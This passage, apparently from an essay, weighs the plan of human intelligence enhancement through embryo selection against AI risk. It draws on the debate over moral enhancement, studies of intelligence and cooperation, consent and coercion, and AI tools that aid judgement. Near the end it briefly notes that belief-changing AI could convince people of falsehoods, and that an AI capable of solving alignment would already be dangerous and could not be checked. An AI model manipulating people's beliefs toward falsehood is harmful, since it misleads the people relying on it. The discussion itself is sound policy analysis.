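The answer to that opening question isn't obvious. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century. People who weren't smart enough to build nuclear weapons or AI would face little more than that natural risk. They would lead poorer and shorter lives, but Benson-Tilsen's version of the test is about survival. A better argument is that people already have these technologies, or soon will, and need the ability to handle them.

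### The power to do harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that ability is what people most lack. John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument in order to attack it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
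3. In a huge population, a few people will want to.
4. Nobody can yet improve human morality enough to prevent this.
5. So faster science is in one respect a change for the worse until somebody can.

A simple calculation illustrates the third step. If each person with the means to cause a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent when 1,000 people have the means and about 63 per cent when 100,000 do. To bring the risk back to 1 per cent, each person would have to become about 100 times less likely to act.

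Harris calls the claim that it is easier to do harm than good "manifestly absurd". His example is Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that chances to save so many people are rare, while most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. A life also depends on many conditions, and losing one can end it, while preserving it requires keeping nearly all of them. Destroying all life would permanently change the trajectory, in Ord's terms, whereas a rescuer saves the world only until the next threat.

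Harris is more persuasive about the remedy. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. He doubts that a drug could remove hatred of the innocent while leaving a proper aversion to cruelty intact. Carter and Gordon go further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), arguing that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be cleanly separated. Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that science may need cognitive enhancement to find any way of improving morality, and Gordon and Ragonese raise the same problem in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu agree that research must continue. They want some of it to go into moral enhancement, and ask why people can't have both kinds of enhancement.

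Their objection still applies to a plan to enhance people first, because research in biology would continue during a halt on AI. Enhanced biologists could make dangerous viruses as well as vaccines, and under this plan they would train in a world with no superintelligent AI to defend it.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen raises a related worry against his own side, that greater intelligence might speed up dangerous AI more than alignment. A three-year-old with an adult's strength would be a disaster, but would do little damage with an adult's self-control as well. Building powerful AI offers money, quick feedback and work for many moderately able people at once. Alignment needs patience and rare insight, and few experiments show whether an idea is right. Even speeding up both equally would not help. If alignment takes 30 years and dangerous AI takes 10, doubling the speed of both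 cuts those times to 15 and 5, so dangerous AI still arrives first.

### Test scores, cooperation and judgement

Some evidence suggests that more intelligent people cooperate better. Garett Jones compared decades of experiments at American universities with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In 2008 he reported that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average entrance-test score. But universities differ in other ways too. Eugenio Proto and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2019 by sorting players into groups by their scores on a reasoning test. The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more as the game went on, mainly when players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a later loss.

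That resembles the choice facing rival AI companies. But these experiments measured how well players served their own long-term interests, and a group that wanted to do harm could use the same skill. Persson and Savulescu's argument is also about a few dangerous people, and raising the average would not remove them.

The findings on judgement are mixed. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that people with higher scores on reasoning tests made more accurate forecasts in a tournament on world events. Keith Stanovich and colleagues found in a 2013 review that intelligence did little to protect people from myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports what they already believe. Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers would overcome this bias.

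A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* offers a cruder test. Millions of people probably have IQs above 145, but almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This may show that intelligence does little to improve strategic judgment, or that many intelligent people have considered the danger and disagree about it. A better test would compare forecasting, bias and cooperation between siblings with different polygenic scores, since the plan relies on the same genetic differences.

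### Consent, inequality and coercion

The first children born from ten standard deviations of embryo selection would be the test of whether it is safe, and unlike adult volunteers, they could not have consented. A careful regulator would want to wait for the result, so the ethical objection would also mean a further delay.

The children could also choose other work. If 1 in 100 chose alignment, the plan would need 100,000 children to get 1,000 researchers. At Benson-Tilsen's very rough figure of $100,000 per child for the selection step, that would cost $10 billion, much less than companies spend on AI. Finding enough parents would be harder than raising the money. He expects many to take part because the same technology could reduce their children's risk of disease, a point he repeats in *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*.

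Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced people might seize power, but they think the problem is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence slowly, and work in well-designed institutions. Those conditions suit adults, but nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic, and Benson-Tilsen considers germline engineering the method most likely to work.

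Access is also a dilemma, because limiting the technology to a few families could produce a ruling class, while opening it to everyone means nobody chooses who gains the extra ability. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access because he thinks restricting it would be unworkable and wrong, and he hopes a more able majority would keep dangerous people in check. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* mentions possible benefits for people who are not enhanced, including cheaper goods, faster science and help against pandemics, though these would not determine who holds power.

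A government might coerce parents into joining the programme, or coerce the children into joining its own AI projects. Persson and Savulescu have argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever becomes safe and effective, and *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reviews the debate that followed.

The halt itself would need the most force. Governments can find large data centres, but theoretical work needs only ordinary computers. Even if a ban slowed the growth of software efficiency from threefold a year to 30 per cent a year, the same AI would need about 700 times less computing power after 25 years. The ban would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller machines, and eventually research papers.

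### Using AI to improve human judgement

AI itself might improve people's judgement before superintelligent AI arrives. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up AI applications that help people reason, forecast and reach agreements. An extra year or two could be enough to build and test such tools.

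Early trials are encouraging. In *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that after people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they endorsed, their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The same year, Michael Tessler and colleagues used AI to draft statements that groups of British people with opposing views could accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But an AI that can change people's beliefs may also be able to convince them of something false. People may also make better decisions with AI without gaining better judgement, as with the Turkish students who did well with a chatbot but did worse once they lost it.

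Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly to using AI to solve the alignment problem itself. They argue that an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and that people could neither train it on known solutions nor check its answer. Much of this objection doesn't apply to AI tools for forecasting or mediation, because they can be less capable and people can score their results.

Somebody would still have to decide whether a proposed superintelligence was safe. Formal proof could help with part of that decision, as it has in mathematics, but only if people first state the goal correctly. The goal "acts in people's interests" is much harder to state correctly than the Riemann hypothesis.
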